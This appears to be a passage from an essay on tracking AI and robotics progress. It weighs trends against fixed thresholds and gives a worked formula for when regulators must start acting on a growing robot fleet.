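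A trend is also harder to dispute than a single demonstration, such as a robot working in one kitchen. A lucky run or a staged video makes little difference to a series of 20 measurements taken by outsiders. The series also shows when progress suddenly speeds up, even if no threshold is near. The most valuable series of this kind is probably the number of people AI systems still need, which nobody has published.

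But trends can mislead. Lee points out that ten years ago Waymo's software already handled 99% of cases correctly, and people tried to extrapolate when it would reach 99.99%, which turned out to be very hard to predict. The last failures may have different causes from the first, and a smooth curve doesn't show this. Progress could also jump abruptly if a new general model improves every robot it can control.

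People also get used to gradual change. If the number of robots in a city grows by 6% a month, it doubles within a year, but no single month's increase seems large enough to require a response. Thresholds guard against this, and laws need them anyway, because an official can't enforce a rule without a definite cutoff. It therefore makes sense to measure continuously and agree in advance on several levels at which somebody must act.

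Those levels should depend on how fast the quantity grows and how long the response takes. If *D* is the level at which the danger begins, *r* the time a response needs and *d* the doubling time, people have to start by the time the quantity reaches

*D* / 2^(*r*/*d*)

Suppose that a fleet of 1 million robots under one company's software would be dangerous, that such fleets double every seven months, and that new security rules take 21 months to write and enforce. A fleet would double three times in those 21 months, so work on the rules has to begin by the time it reaches 125,000 robots. A legislator who waited until it reached 500,000 would have only seven months left.

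The formula's result is only as accurate as the doubling time used in it. If growth sped up to a doubling every four months just after the fleet passed 125,000, the fleet would reach a million in a year, nine months before the rules were ready. Anyone setting such a level should therefore put it well below the calculated figure and recalculate with each new count.
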